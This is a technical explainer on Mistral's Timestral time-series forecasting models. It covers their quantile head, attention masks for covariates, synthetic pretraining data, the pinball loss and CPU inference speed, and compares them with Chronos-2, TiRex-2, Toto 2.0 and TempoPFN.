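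Separating temporal attention from attention across series saves much computation. Eight series of 64 patches make 512 tokens, and attention among all of them would require about 262,000 weights per head. Temporal attention within each series requires 32,768 weights, and attention across the eight series at each position requires 4,096, so the two together need about a seventh as many. Moirai 1.0 instead joined all variates into one long sequence, which requires more computation.

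### How the head keeps the quantiles in order

After the last block, a second two-layer network turns each output into quantiles. A network that predicted the 21 quantiles independently could put the 55% quantile at 64.5°C and the 60% quantile at 64.3°C. Those values would be inconsistent, because any temperature below 64.3°C is also below 64.5°C.

Timestral's head can't make this mistake. It predicts the median directly and reaches the other quantiles in steps away from it. For each step the network produces a raw number $a$, which may be negative, and the head converts it into a positive increment with the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^{a})$. The increments accumulate upwards from the median for the higher quantiles and downwards for the lower ones. Four neighbouring levels might look like this, using the pump's mean of 64°C and standard deviation of 2°C to convert back to degrees:

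| Level | Raw output | Increment | Quantile, rescaled | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −1.5 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 63.8°C |
| 50% | 0.10 | none | 0.10 | 64.2°C |
| 55% | −2.0 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 64.5°C |
| 60% | −1.0 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 65.1°C |

Converting to degrees preserves the order, because the hyperbolic sine always increases and the standard deviation is positive. For the same reason, the median of the rescaled values converts into the median temperature. Their mean generally would not convert into the mean temperature, because the hyperbolic sine is curved.

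Toto 2.0 predicts its nine quantiles without constraining their order, then sorts them when it makes a forecast. Either method gives the user quantiles in the right order. Timestral's also keeps them in order during training, but an error in one quantile can carry over to others. The 99% quantile is the median plus ten increments, so an error in the increment at 55% shifts every higher quantile too, unless a later increment compensates. With either method, the quantiles can be in order but too close together, which makes the forecast's probabilities wrong.

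A user who wants a level between two of the 21, such as 97.5%, can interpolate. Ansari and colleagues do this for Chronos-2, which has the same levels, by drawing a straight line between the two nearest ones.

### Where the parameters sit

Petralia and colleagues publish only the total for each model, but the dimensions are detailed enough for an estimate of the parts. With width $d$, an attention layer has five matrices of size $d \times d$, for the query, key, value, gate and output. A feed-forward layer has three matrices of size $d \times \tfrac{8}{3}d$. A block therefore has about $5d^2 + 8d^2 = 13d^2$ parameters, and every fourth block has another $5d^2$ for attention across variates. For $n$ blocks the total is

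$$n\left(13+\tfrac{5}{4}\right)d^2 = 14.25\,n\,d^2.$$

In the 209M model this gives 24 blocks of about 7.7 million parameters each and six variate-attention layers of about 2.9 million each, or 201.7 million in total. Almost all of the remaining 7.6 million are in the patch embedding and the quantile head. To split them between these two networks, the estimate below assumes that each has a hidden layer four times as wide as the model. Petralia and colleagues don't give that width, but the resulting estimate matches all four published totals to the first decimal place.

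| Part (estimated) | 209M model | 5M model |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal attention | 70.8M (34%) | 1.47M (28%) |
| Feed-forward layers | 113.2M (54%) | 2.36M (45%) |
| Attention across variates | 17.7M (8%) | 0.37M (7%) |
| Patch embedding | 2.6M (1%) | 0.21M (4%) |
| Quantile head | 4.9M (2%) | 0.79M (15%) |

The quantile head takes up a much larger share of the 5M model than of the larger ones because it outputs 21 × 32 = 672 numbers per patch in all four models. From the smallest model to the largest, the width grows fourfold and the depth threefold, so the blocks grow by a factor of 48, but the whole model grows only by a factor of 40.

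Attention across variates has nothing to mix when the user forecasts a single series. Podest and colleagues then skip the corresponding layers in TiRex-2, which hold more than half of the parameters, so only 38.4 million of the 82.5 million are active. Petralia and colleagues don't mention this shortcut for Timestral, where it would save little.

### Which series can inform which

Every variate is a target, a past-only covariate or a known-future covariate. A variate's role determines which other variates its tokens can attend to in the variate-attention layers.

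| Role of the series | Can draw on targets | Can draw on past-only covariates | Can draw on known-future covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past-only covariate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Known-future covariate | No | No | Yes |

A series' role also affects its attention over time. Targets and past-only covariates attend only to their own past, while the context tokens of a known-future covariate attend to the whole window, including the horizon. If the production schedule has a shutdown on Friday, the schedule's token for Thursday can reflect it, which is useful if the plant runs its pumps harder on Thursday to build up stock. In TimesFM-3, attention along time is causal for every series, as Jain and Sen explain, so the schedule's token for Thursday contains no information about Friday.

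Letting a covariate look ahead creates a risk in training, because DHF keeps the observed values of future patches in the sequence for use by later forecasts. Suppose the model is learning to forecast a pump's temperature in patch 5 from patches 0 to 3, and suppose the production schedule could draw on the temperature. The answer could then reach the forecast in four steps:

1. In a variate-attention layer, the schedule's context token for patch 5 draws on the temperature's context token for patch 5, which holds the true readings.
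2. In the next block's temporal attention, the schedule's context token for patch 3 draws on its token for patch 5, and the readings move back in time.
3. In the block after that, the schedule's prediction token for patch 5 draws on its context token for patch 3.
4. In the next variate-attention layer, the temperature's prediction token for patch 5 draws on the schedule's prediction token and receives the readings it is supposed to forecast.

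The later steps are all allowed. Using future readings this way takes only two variate-attention layers, so even the 5M model, which has just two, could learn to do it. Its training error would fall sharply, but its forecasts would be poor in real use, where the future readings don't exist. Timestral's mask prevents this by blocking the first step.

Podest and colleagues prove that a very similar mask in TiRex-2 keeps target tokens from depending on later target values. Suppose this holds after some number of blocks. In the next block, the layers along time give a target token information only from its own past. The layers across variates may give it information from a covariate's future, but that information includes no target values, because covariates never draw on targets. The property therefore holds after that block too, and so on through the network. The same reasoning applies to Timestral.

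Timestral's mask is stricter than TiRex-2's in one respect. As Podest and colleagues define TiRex-2's mask, a known-future covariate can draw on a past-only one. During training, the known-future covariate could carry tomorrow's count of passers-by back to today, and the model could come to rely on a number it won't have in use. The proof doesn't rule this out, since it covers only targets. Petralia and colleagues prevent this by allowing known-future covariates to draw only on each other.

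Petralia and colleagues describe the rule that past-only covariates can't draw on targets as a modelling choice. The rule isn't needed to prevent leakage, because both kinds of series draw only on the past. It treats covariates as outside influences that the target doesn't affect. This assumption suits the weather better than the speed of a cooling fan that reacts to the pump's temperature. A user who expects influence in both directions can declare the fan speed as a second target and ignore its forecast.

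Other causal models bring in known-future values more simply. *CITRAS-FM* (Yamaguchi, Suemitsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7M-parameter model from Hitachi that forecasts one patch at a time and has a layer that shifts known-future covariates by one patch. When the target's token for patch 3 produces the forecast for patch 4, it can then use the covariate's token for patch 4. On the 42 fev-bench tasks with covariates, the model had 39.0% less error than Seasonal Naive with this layer and 36.4% less without it. On tasks with a single series, the difference was only 0.3 points, as expected. Small models can thus gain from good access to future covariates, but each CITRAS-FM forecast reaches only one patch ahead, while Timestral's covariate tokens reach to the end of the horizon.

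### How often to mix variates

Developers disagree about how many layers a model needs for sharing information between series. Chronos-2 has one such layer in every block, and TimesFM-3 alternates them with layers that work along time. According to *t0*, 8 of the 24 attention layers in t0-alpha, an earlier relative of t0-gamma, work across series. Timestral-209M has 6 out of 30, and Toto 2.0 has only one, in its last block.

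Chronos-2, unlike Timestral, also has no masks for roles. Its users put related series into a group, and at each patch position every series in the group can draw on every other. This can't leak future target values because they are never in the input. Only the presence of future values distinguishes a known-future covariate from the other series. A group can also hold separate series that resemble each other, such as the sales of similar products, so that one with a short history can benefit from the rest.

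Toto 2.0 does nearly all its processing along time before it combines information from different series. A rise in vibration can still change the temperature forecast, but no later layer can relate the combined information to earlier patches. In Timestral-209M, most variate-attention layers have many blocks after them.

This may not be an advantage for Timestral, because Khwaja and colleagues arrived at their design by experiment. They tried placing the layer at intervals of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 in a 12-layer, 10M test model, and the best configuration had it only at the end. However, they judged the results on validation data from GIFT-Eval, which Ansari and colleagues treat as a benchmark of single series, so mixing may have done little to improve the scores. Petralia and colleagues report no comparison of different intervals.

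Ansari and colleagues ran Chronos-2 on fev-bench with and without exchange between series, which gives the best indication of how much mixing helps. The gains were largest on tasks with covariates and only modest on the 26 tasks with several targets and no covariates. One explanation they offer for the modest gains is that a long history of one variable often reflects the state of the whole system. A pump's temperature record, for instance, may already contain most of what its vibration would add, but it can't contain next week's production schedule. If this holds for Timestral, the rules for known-future covariates probably matter more than the number of variate-attention layers.

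### What the network has to infer

Petralia and colleagues leave out several inputs that a forecaster might expect: timestamps, sampling frequency, and the names and units of the series. The model also gets no label for a series' role, which enters only through the masks and the choice of normalisation. The network therefore has to infer the length of the cycles, the delay between one series and another, and whether a covariate pushes the target up or down.

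The position embeddings help less with cycles than the 15-minute example suggests, because they count patches, not time steps. In that example, a daily cycle has 96 steps and fills exactly three patches, so the afternoon peak always falls at the same place within its patch. In hourly data, a daily cycle has 24 steps but a patch has 32, so the peak's place within the patch shifts and repeats only every third patch, or four days later. The patch embedding has to record where in the patch the peak falls, and later layers have to account for the shift. Chronos-2's patch embedding also receives the relative position of every time step, which helps somewhat, but it gets no calendar dates either.

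Flags depend on the history in the same way. A one might mean a holiday, a promotion or a planned shutdown, and the network can distinguish these only by what happened to the target the last time the flag was one. If the flag has been zero throughout the context, a one in the forecast period indicates something unusual, but the model has almost no evidence of its effect. This can happen even with a long history, because the longest context in Timestral's training was 32,768 steps, or 341 days of 15-minute readings. A forecast made on 24 December would not have the previous Christmas in its context. Using hourly averages would include it, because the same number of steps would cover more than three and a half years.

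Timestral also trains without dropout or stochastic depth, which randomly switch off parts of a network or whole layers to keep it from memorising its training data. Toto 2.0 has no dropout either. Both models learn largely from artificial series, which developers can generate in almost unlimited numbers, so memorisation is probably less of a risk than with a small set of real series.

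## Training on synthetic series first and real series second

Petralia and colleagues train all four Timestral models in two stages, pretraining and then post-training. During pretraining, programs called generators produce every series, and the context is 8,192 steps long. Post-training is much shorter. It mixes real series with synthetic ones and extends the context to 32,768 steps. Carriero and colleagues used the same order for MacroCast.

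Leaving the long contexts until last saves computation, because the common patterns can be learned from shorter ones. A context of 8,192 steps makes 256 patches and one of 32,768 makes 1,024, and four times as many patches need 16 times as many attention weights. Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-2 in a similar way, updating its parameters 2 million times on contexts of up to 2,048 steps, then another 100,000 times on contexts of up to 8,192. The second stage lowered the error of single-value forecasts on GIFT-Eval by about 3%, mainly on series with readings every few minutes or more often.

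A year of hourly readings is 8,760 steps, slightly more than the pretraining context can hold, so Timestral can only learn to compare this week with the same week last year in the second stage, which has a longer context. That stage also introduces the real data, so any improvement could come from either change.

### What the generators produce

The synthetic corpus contains single series with many kinds of trend, seasonal pattern and noise, at different time resolutions. Some have regime changes, in which the series starts to follow different rules, or level shifts, in which it jumps and stays at the new level. Others have brief local events or consist of counts, such as the number of faults per hour. Petralia and colleagues list these features but give no formulas. Other developers have published generators that produce most of the features.

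One of these is KernelSynth, which Amazon developed for the first Chronos model. It draws random curves from a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over curves. A function called a kernel sets how strongly a curve's values at any two times are related. A periodic kernel gives repeating curves, and a linear kernel gives straight trends. KernelSynth picks several kernels at random and adds or multiplies them. Adding a periodic kernel to a linear one gives a cycle on top of a trend, while multiplying them gives a cycle whose swings grow over time.

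Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *TempoPFN*, describe ten generators for a forecasting model of that name that they trained entirely on synthetic data. Separate programs make sawtooth patterns, steps, spikes and series based on techniques for synthesising sound. The most elaborate one simulates the equation

$$dy_t = \theta(\mu - y_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t,$$

in which the value $y_t$ drifts back towards a mean $\mu$ at speed $\theta$ while random shocks of size $\sigma$ push it away. The generator switches at random between two sets of these parameters, and each set can also change gradually. With a mean of 40°C in one regime and 64°C in the other, the result would look rather like the temperature of a pump that someone turns on and off.

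Moroshan and colleagues then distort many of the series to imitate faults in real data. They cut off values above or below a limit, as a sensor with a restricted range would, or round them to a few levels. These and other changes lowered the model's probabilistic error on GIFT-Eval by 5.4%.

### From single series to dependent ones

A model trained only on separate series could not learn how one series affects another. Petralia and colleagues therefore combine single series through linear and nonlinear dependencies, drawing on methods from Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and two other projects. Ansari and colleagues explain the Chronos-2 method in the most detail. Some of their programs mix the values of several series at the same time step, for example by adding the sales of three shops to make a fourth series. Others make one series depend on earlier values of another.

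Suppose a program first generates a load series $x$ for a pump and then computes its temperature $y$ as

$$y_t = 0.8\,y_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_{t-2} + \text{noise}.$$

If the load rises by one unit and stays there, the temperature rises by 0.5 two steps later and eventually by $0.5/(1-0.8) = 2.5$ in total. The numbers and the delay vary between training examples, so the network can't memorise them and has to learn to estimate them from the context.

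The same pair of series can make several kinds of training task. If both are targets, the model forecasts both. If the load is a past-only covariate, the model has the load values it needs to forecast the next two temperatures, but later temperatures depend on load values it doesn't have. If the load is a known-future covariate, the model is given those values too. Petralia and colleagues assign these roles in a random subset of the multivariate series and compute the training error on the targets alone.

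They don't explain whether the choice of covariate depends on which series drives which. If it doesn't, the load will sometimes be the covariate and the temperature the target, and the model will learn to work backwards from an effect to its cause. This is useful practice for past-only covariates, but less so for known-future ones, because users rarely know an effect's future values when they don't know its cause's.

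### Why synthetic series can teach forecasting

Petralia and colleagues justify this training by treating Timestral as a prior-data fitted network (PFN), an idea that dates from 2022. The argument has four premises:

1. Every series comes from some process $f$, a rule with random elements that the forecaster doesn't know.
2. The generators define a prior $p(f)$, the probability of each process before anyone has looked at the data. If a quarter of the generated series contain a level shift, the prior probability of a level shift is one quarter.
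3. Each training example is a draw from this prior. The program picks a process and generates a series from it, and the network has to forecast the later part of the series from the earlier part.
4. Many processes could have produced the same context. The forecast with the lowest expected error takes all of them into account, giving more weight to those that are common in the prior and fit the context well.

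A large enough network with enough training should therefore approximate the posterior predictive distribution, the probability of each possible future given the context:

$$p(y_{t+1:t+H} \mid y_{1:t}) = \int p(y_{t+1:t+H} \mid y_{1:t}, f)\; p(f \mid y_{1:t})\, df.$$

The first factor in the integral is the forecast that process $f$ would give, and the second is the probability that $f$ produced the context. The integral is therefore the average of all the processes' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities. During training, the network learns to approximate this average directly from the context, without computing the integral explicitly.

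A small example shows how much the prior matters. Suppose the generators produce only two kinds of jump. In a brief event, the series has a 50% chance of returning to its old level at each step, while in a level shift it never returns. Events make up 80% of the jumps and shifts 20%. A pump's temperature has just jumped and stayed high for three more readings. An event would last that long with probability $0.5^3 = 0.125$, so the probability of a shift is now

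$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.125} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The next reading will be high if this is a shift or an event that lasts another step, so the chance of a high reading is $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 83\%$. The other 17% is the chance of a return to the old level, so the 10% quantile is at that level. If the generators had instead produced 80% shifts and 20% events, the chance of a return after the same readings would be only 1.5%, and the model's 10% quantile would stay high.

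This is why Petralia and colleagues treat the mix of training data as a central design choice. If the generators produce too much unpredictable variation, the model's ranges will be too wide even for regular series, and if they produce too little, the ranges will be too narrow.

The PFN argument also covers models trained on real data, such as electricity records, because real series are draws from unknown processes too, as Petralia and colleagues note. Timestral's second stage changes the prior by adding real series. The argument therefore doesn't show that synthetic data is better than real data. The advantages of synthetic data are more practical. It is almost unlimited, and developers can control the mixture and include dependencies that are scarce in public datasets. Synthetic series also can't contain a benchmark's test data, although the real series in the second stage might.

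### A process that no generator produces

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a process given the context is proportional to its prior probability times how well it explains the context:

$$p(f \mid y_{1:t}) \propto p(y_{1:t} \mid f)\, p(f).$$

If the generators never produce a process, $p(f)$ is zero and no amount of history can raise it. Suppose the pump in the example has a cleaning cycle that keeps its temperature high for exactly four readings. After the fourth, the temperature always falls, but the forecast still gives an 83% chance that it stays high. Fifty earlier cleaning cycles in the context would not change the forecast, because neither kind of jump in the prior has a fixed length.

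Timestral's generators cover far more than two processes, and a network doesn't compute the integral exactly, so it may also handle patterns somewhat outside its training data. The evidence from Chronos-2, whose multivariate training data is all synthetic, is mixed. It trained on groups of at most 32 series, yet Ansari and colleagues found that its forecasts kept improving as groups grew to about 256 series. But it works best when one series follows another within about 30 time steps, and they recommend fine-tuning or coarser data for longer delays. They don't explain why, but one possibility is that the synthetic data contains too few long delays.

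They also tested Chronos-2 on river flow after rain, a physical process that its generators don't simulate. The model forecast a year of flow in 1,582 German river basins from past flow, rainfall, temperature and sunlight. It received the weather for the forecast year as known-future covariates. The score was Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the average flow. The median was 0.15 without the weather and 0.68 with it. Dependencies learned from synthetic series carried over to a real system fairly well, but a group of neural networks trained on these basins scored 0.90. Chronos-2 matched that only after fine-tuning on the same basins.

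Moroshan and colleagues tested the effect of missing processes more directly by retraining TempoPFN several times, leaving out a different generator each time. Without the generator based on the equation above, the probabilistic error on GIFT-Eval rose by 26%, and the single-value forecasts became slightly worse than Seasonal Naive. No other omission raised the probabilistic error by more than 14%. Leaving out one of the two Gaussian-process generators raised it by only 2%, probably because the other produces similar series. The variety of processes therefore seems to matter more than the number of generators.

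### How the pinball loss produces quantiles

The PFN argument also depends on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Timestral's is the pinball loss. For an outcome $y$ and a forecast $\hat q_\tau$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, it is

$$\rho_\tau(e) = \max\big(\tau e,\ (\tau-1)e\big), \qquad e = y - \hat q_\tau.$$

Suppose the level is 0.9 and the outcome is 10. A forecast of 8 is too low by 2 and has a loss of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. A forecast of 12 is too high by 2 and has a loss of $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. At this level, the loss for a forecast that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount.

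If the outcome were known to be 10, the best forecast would be 10 at every quantile level. The forecasts differ between levels because similar contexts lead to different outcomes, and the model must produce its forecast before the outcome is known. Suppose the model's 90% quantile forecast is 12 on 100 occasions with the same context, and 95 outcomes fall below 12 and five above. Lowering the forecast slightly reduces the loss by 0.1 per unit on each of the 95 and adds 0.9 per unit on each of the five. The total loss falls by 9.5 and rises by 4.5 per unit, so a lower forecast is better. The two amounts are equal when 90 outcomes are below the forecast and ten are above, which is the definition of the 90% quantile.

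The same reasoning works at any level. If $F(q)$ is the probability that the outcome falls below $q$, the expected loss changes with $q$ at the rate

$$(1-\tau)F(q) - \tau\big(1-F(q)\big) = F(q) - \tau,$$

which is zero when $F(q) = \tau$. At level 0.5, errors in both directions cost the same and the best forecast is the median. Petralia and colleagues average the loss over all 21 levels with equal weight. The network therefore learns the quantiles of the posterior predictive distribution at each time step.

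The pinball loss also limits the influence of extreme values. Khwaja and colleagues point out that its slope depends on whether the forecast is too high or too low, but not on the size of the error. If the forecast is 10, an outcome of 1,010 pulls it upwards no harder than an outcome of 11. With squared error, it would pull 1,000 times as hard. The drawback is that the slope doesn't show how far the forecast has to move, which was one reason Khwaja and colleagues changed the algorithm that adjusts Toto 2.0's parameters.

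### How much synthetic data other models use

Many forecasting models are trained partly on synthetic series, and the synthetic share has generally grown. Petralia and colleagues give the share for most of the models below. The Chronos-2 figure is inferred from Ansari and colleagues, who report that half of its training tasks are multivariate and that all of those are synthetic.

| Model | Synthetic share of pretraining |
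|---|---|
| Early TimesFM | 20% |
| Chronos | 10% |
| TiRex | About a third |
| Chronos-2 | At least half |
| Toto 2.0 | 57.5% |
| TempoPFN | 100% |
| Timestral | 100%, then a mixture with real data |

Toto 2.0's training resembles Timestral's more than its share of synthetic data suggests. Like Mistral, Khwaja and colleagues pretrained on a large supply of data that they controlled and added more varied real series later. Their pretraining data was 57.5% synthetic series made with TempoPFN's method and 42.5% measurements of Datadog's own computer systems. They left out public datasets because the best mixtures in their tests on a small model excluded them. They used public data only to fine-tune a version of the largest model, where it made up 45% of the mixture.

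### What synthetic data achieves without real data

The best evidence on the value of each kind of data comes from Chronos-2, because Ansari and colleagues trained the same network on different data. The table shows the percentage by which each version's probabilistic error was lower than Seasonal Naive's, before training on longer contexts.

| Training data for Chronos-2 | fev-bench | Chronos Benchmark II | GIFT-Eval |
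|---|---|---|---|
| Real and synthetic | 46.9% | 45.8% | 50.1% |
| Synthetic only | 44.9% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| Real only | 41.9% | 43.1% | 48.4% |

Synthetic data alone did better than real data alone on all three benchmarks and came close to the mixture. The comparison on fev-bench is unfair to real data, because most of its tasks involve several series and the real training data contained only single ones. GIFT-Eval consists mainly of single series, and the two versions were practically equal on its single-value forecasts, at 25.9% and 25.8%. The mixture reached 28.1%, so each kind of data seems to contribute something the other lacks. These results don't yet support leaving real data out of pretraining, though Ansari and colleagues suggested in 2025 that further research might make it unnecessary.

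TempoPFN was trained without any real data. On GIFT-Eval, its probabilistic error was 0.537 times that of Seasonal Naive, lower than TimesFM 2.0's 0.550 and Chronos-Bolt's 0.574. Its single-value error was 0.797 times that of Seasonal Naive, between TimesFM 2.0's 0.758 and Chronos-Bolt's 0.808. On fev-bench, its single-value error was 25.1% below Seasonal Naive's, while Chronos-2's was 35.5% below. Much of that gap is probably due to TempoPFN handling only one series at a time and being unable to use covariates, rather than to the lack of real data.

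The choice of generators can matter more than the choice between synthetic and real data. *Mix, Don't Pick* compares 11 families of generators by training small versions of Chronos and Moirai from scratch on their output. With the same training budget, the worst generator led to up to twice the forecasting error of the best. For both models, an equal mixture of all 11 did at least as well as the best single one, and combining that mixture with real data gave the best training corpus. These results support Mistral's use of varied generators and some real data, but they don't test its decision to keep the real data until the end.

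### What Mistral has not published

Petralia and colleagues don't give the size of the synthetic corpus or the proportions of its different kinds of series. They don't name the real datasets or give their share of the second stage, and they don't report the hardware or the number of training steps in either stage. As a result, nobody outside Mistral can repeat the training or estimate its cost, and users can't check whether the real data included series like their own.

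Several competitors have disclosed more about their training than Mistral has. Ansari and colleagues list 23 real datasets for Chronos-2. Their corpus has about 50 million real single series, many of them mixtures of the originals, plus 10 million synthetic single series and 12 million synthetic multivariate ones, and they report training on four A100 GPUs. Moroshan and colleagues published TempoPFN's generators and training code. Birkel (2025) trained Tiny-TSM, a model with 23 million parameters, on a single A100 in less than a week using synthetic and altered data. That gives a rough idea of how much computing a small forecasting model can require, but not of how much Mistral used.

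As with DHF, Petralia and colleagues report no ablation of the training data, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the architecture. *Morpheus-2.0* (2026) shows that such a test is feasible by comparing three versions of a forecasting model that differ only in the pretraining mixture and its order. For Timestral, a useful first step would be to train the 5M model on series from TempoPFN's public generators and compare it with the released version.

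One such comparison might not be enough, because *Mix, Don't Pick* also found that the ranking of the generators depended on the architecture. Mistral's data could help Timestral's network more than it would help another model. Separating the effect of the data from that of the network would require training at least two networks on each of at least two corpora.

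## What running without a GPU means

Mistral's statement that Timestral needs no GPU applies only to inference, when a trained model makes forecasts. Mistral probably trained Timestral on GPUs, as other developers do with models of this size. According to *t0*, training the 102M-parameter t0-alpha took 28 hours on four Nvidia H100s, which are powerful data-centre GPUs. Podest and colleagues trained TiRex-2 on two H100s. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained CITRAS-FM, which has only 7 million parameters, on one V100, an older Nvidia GPU.

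Almost any neural network can run on a CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, if the user is willing to wait. Saying that a model runs without a GPU therefore means little unless its speed is also given. *The Complexity Router* (2026) describes TimesFM 2.0, TimesFM 2.5 and the first Chronos model as requiring a GPU, and reports response times of 200 to 1,764 ms even with one. Six months later, in *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge*, Pichler, Podest and colleagues (2026) ran TimesFM 2.5 on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer on a single circuit board. The model took about a second to forecast 32 steps from 32 steps of history.

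Whether a second per forecast is fast enough depends on how often new data arrive. Pichler and colleagues treat the interval between arrivals as the time available for updating a forecast. With readings every 15 minutes, one slow machine has 900 seconds and could update the forecasts for hundreds of series. A controller that has to react within 5 ms could not use a model that takes a second.

Petralia and colleagues claim that the Timestral models produce forecasts at a useful speed on an ordinary server CPU. They don't claim this for phones or microcontrollers, and they report no tests on either. With 32-bit numbers, the parameter files range from 21 MB for the smallest model to 837 MB for the largest. A phone could store any of them, but most microcontrollers have at most a few megabytes of memory. The reported timings show that the models run faster on an H100 GPU than on a CPU.

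### The timing test

Petralia and colleagues timed the day-ahead forecast of 96 steps from 2,048 readings of one series, without covariates. The CPU was an AMD EPYC 9454, a 48-core server processor.

| Model | Latency, 8 threads | Latency, 1 thread | Series per second, one CPU core | Series per second, one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 17 ms | 16 ms | 106 | 18,770 |
| Timestral-28M | 31 ms | 56 ms | 24 | 10,730 |
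| Timestral-123M | 85 ms | 210 ms | 5.9 | 4,990 |
| Timestral-209M | 113 ms | 345 ms | 3.5 | 3,650 |

Latency is the time one forecast takes, and a thread is a stream of work that normally occupies one core. The last two columns show throughput, the number of forecasts per second when the hardware processes series in batches of 16 on the CPU core and 256 on the GPU.

Two of the settings make the models faster. The parameters are in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the data the processor has to read. This changes the forecasts by less than 0.2%. PyTorch, the software library that runs the network, also compiles the model, which means it prepares a faster version of the calculation in advance. The latencies are medians of 50 runs after a warm-up, so they leave out the time for loading and compiling the model. A service that restarts for every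 request would take longer, and an older processor without bfloat16 instructions might too.

Another setting, symmetric averaging, slows the models because it takes two passes through the network, which roughly doubles the computation. The model forecasts the series as it is, then forecasts it again with the sign of every value reversed. It reverses the signs of the second forecast and averages the two. Suppose the 90% quantile for a pump is 70°C in the normal forecast, and the 10% quantile is −71°C in the reversed one. Reversing the sign turns the second figure into a 90% quantile of 71°C, so the average is 70.5°C. Petralia and colleagues don't report how much accuracy symmetric averaging adds.

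Extra threads mainly help the larger models. Going from one thread to eight makes the 209M model 3.1 times faster and the 28M model 1.8 times faster, but doesn't speed up the 5M model. Its calculations are probably so small that dividing them among cores takes as much time as it saves.

Running eight threads together on one series at a time is an inefficient way to produce many forecasts, even with the 209M model. It completes about nine forecasts per second, while eight cores working separately on batches should complete about 28, if throughput rises in proportion to the number of cores. Using all eight threads on one forecast makes sense when somebody is waiting for it. For a scheduled run over thousands of series, one thread per core is better, and 2 to 32 cores, depending on the model, can then forecast 100,000 series every 15 minutes.

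One H100 GPU still matches the throughput of about 1,040 CPU cores with the 209M model and about 180 with the 5M model. Compared with all 48 cores of the EPYC, it would be about 22 times as fast with the largest model but less than 4 times as fast with the smallest, probably because the smallest model doesn't give the GPU enough work to keep it busy. Petralia and colleagues don't report prices or energy use, so these ratios don't show which hardware is cheaper per forecast.

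### Different figures in the launch post

Mistral's launch post, published two weeks earlier, gave different latencies for what appears to be the same task, also on eight threads. It has direct figures only for the smallest and largest models. The table's other two values are calculated from the post's comparisons with the 209M model: the 28M model is "five times faster", and the 123M model has three quarters of the latency.

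| Model | Launch post | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 10 ms | 17 ms |
| Timestral-28M | about 28 ms | 31 ms |
| Timestral-123M | about 105 ms | 85 ms |
| Timestral-209M | 140 ms | 113 ms |

In the technical report, the 5M model is 70% slower and the 209M model 19% faster than in the earlier test, so no single conversion factor reconciles the two sets of latencies. The 28M model's latency hardly differs. Its speed advantage over the 209M model falls from 5 times to 3.6 times, mainly because that model is faster in the report.

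The launch post gives the number of threads, the history and the horizon, but describes the processor only as a "standard server CPU". It doesn't state whether the test used bfloat16, compiled code or symmetric averaging. The cause of the differences is therefore unknown. The technical report's figures are better for planning because a user can reproduce its settings.

The 5M model's latency also varies within the technical report. In a separate set of runs, Petralia and colleagues lengthened the context from 2,048 to 32,768 steps, and latency rose about 9- to 12-fold across the models. The 5M model took 119 ms at 32,768 steps, which implies 10 to 13 ms at 2,048 steps rather than 17 ms. A difference of a few milliseconds between two tests of the smallest model therefore means little.

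### Why a forecast takes so little computation

A rough count of operations helps to explain these speeds. For each token that passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The day-ahead forecast has 67 tokens, 64 for the context and three for the horizon, so one pass through the 209M model takes about

$$67 \times 209\ \text{million} \times 2 \approx 28\ \text{billion operations}.$$

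Symmetric averaging doubles this to 56 billion. This estimate, which is not from Petralia and colleagues, leaves out computing the attention weights, which adds about 1% at this length. It also slightly overcounts the patch embedding and the quantile head, because each processes only some of the tokens. At 3.5 forecasts per second, the estimate implies that one CPU core performs about 200 billion operations per second.

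A language model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations for every token it generates. One pass of Timestral-209M, which forecasts a whole day, therefore takes about as much computation as generating two tokens.

Small size, patching and the single pass reduce the computation by very different amounts. The table applies the same estimate to other ways of making the day-ahead forecast, with one pass per forecast instead of two.

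| Way of making the forecast | Tokens processed | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M as released | 67 | 28 |
| Timestral-5M | 67 | 0.7 |
| A model with 2.5 billion parameters | 67 | 335 |
| 209M model, one token per time step | 2,144 | about 1,200 |
| 209M model, patch by patch, storing nothing | 195 | 82 |
| 209M model, patch by patch, storing intermediate results | 66 | 28 |

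Patching makes the largest difference for the 209M model. With one token per time step, the forecast would take more than 40 times as many operations, about a quarter of them for attention weights. Patching gives Timestral no advantage over most rivals, since t0, Toto 2.0 and TiRex-2 also use 32-step patches. Chronos-2 uses 16-step patches, so it processes about twice as many tokens. Although it has only 120 million parameters, it needs about 32 billion operations for the same forecast, slightly more than Timestral-209M.

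How much faster a smaller model runs depends on which models are compared. Timestral-209M needs about a twelfth as many operations as a model with 2.5 billion parameters, and measured speeds roughly agree. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) reports that the largest Toto 2.0 model took 28.5 seconds to make 10,000 forecasts on one H100, while Timestral-209M would take 2.7 seconds at its measured rate. The two tests had different settings, so the tenfold gap is only a rough guide. Within the Timestral family, the 5M model needs a fortieth as many operations as the 209M model but is only 22 times faster on one thread, because part of the time each forecast takes doesn't depend on model size.

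Timestral's single pass saves little on a one-day forecast. A model that forecasts patch by patch needs three passes, but if it stores its intermediate results, it processes 66 tokens, one fewer than Timestral. For a 1,024-step forecast, it would process 95 tokens with storage and 2,544 without, compared with Timestral's 96. The count without storage is about 26 times Timestral's.

The single pass reduces the number of calls to the network from 32 to one for a 1,024-step forecast. Each call has a fixed overhead, which Pichler and colleagues measured by giving nine models a very short input and then a longer one with up to four times as many patches. Latency rose by no more than 35% in eight of the nine. Most of the time in a call that processes only a few patches is therefore overhead, so 32 small calls in a row could take much longer than one large call with the same number of operations.

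### Long histories, many series and covariates

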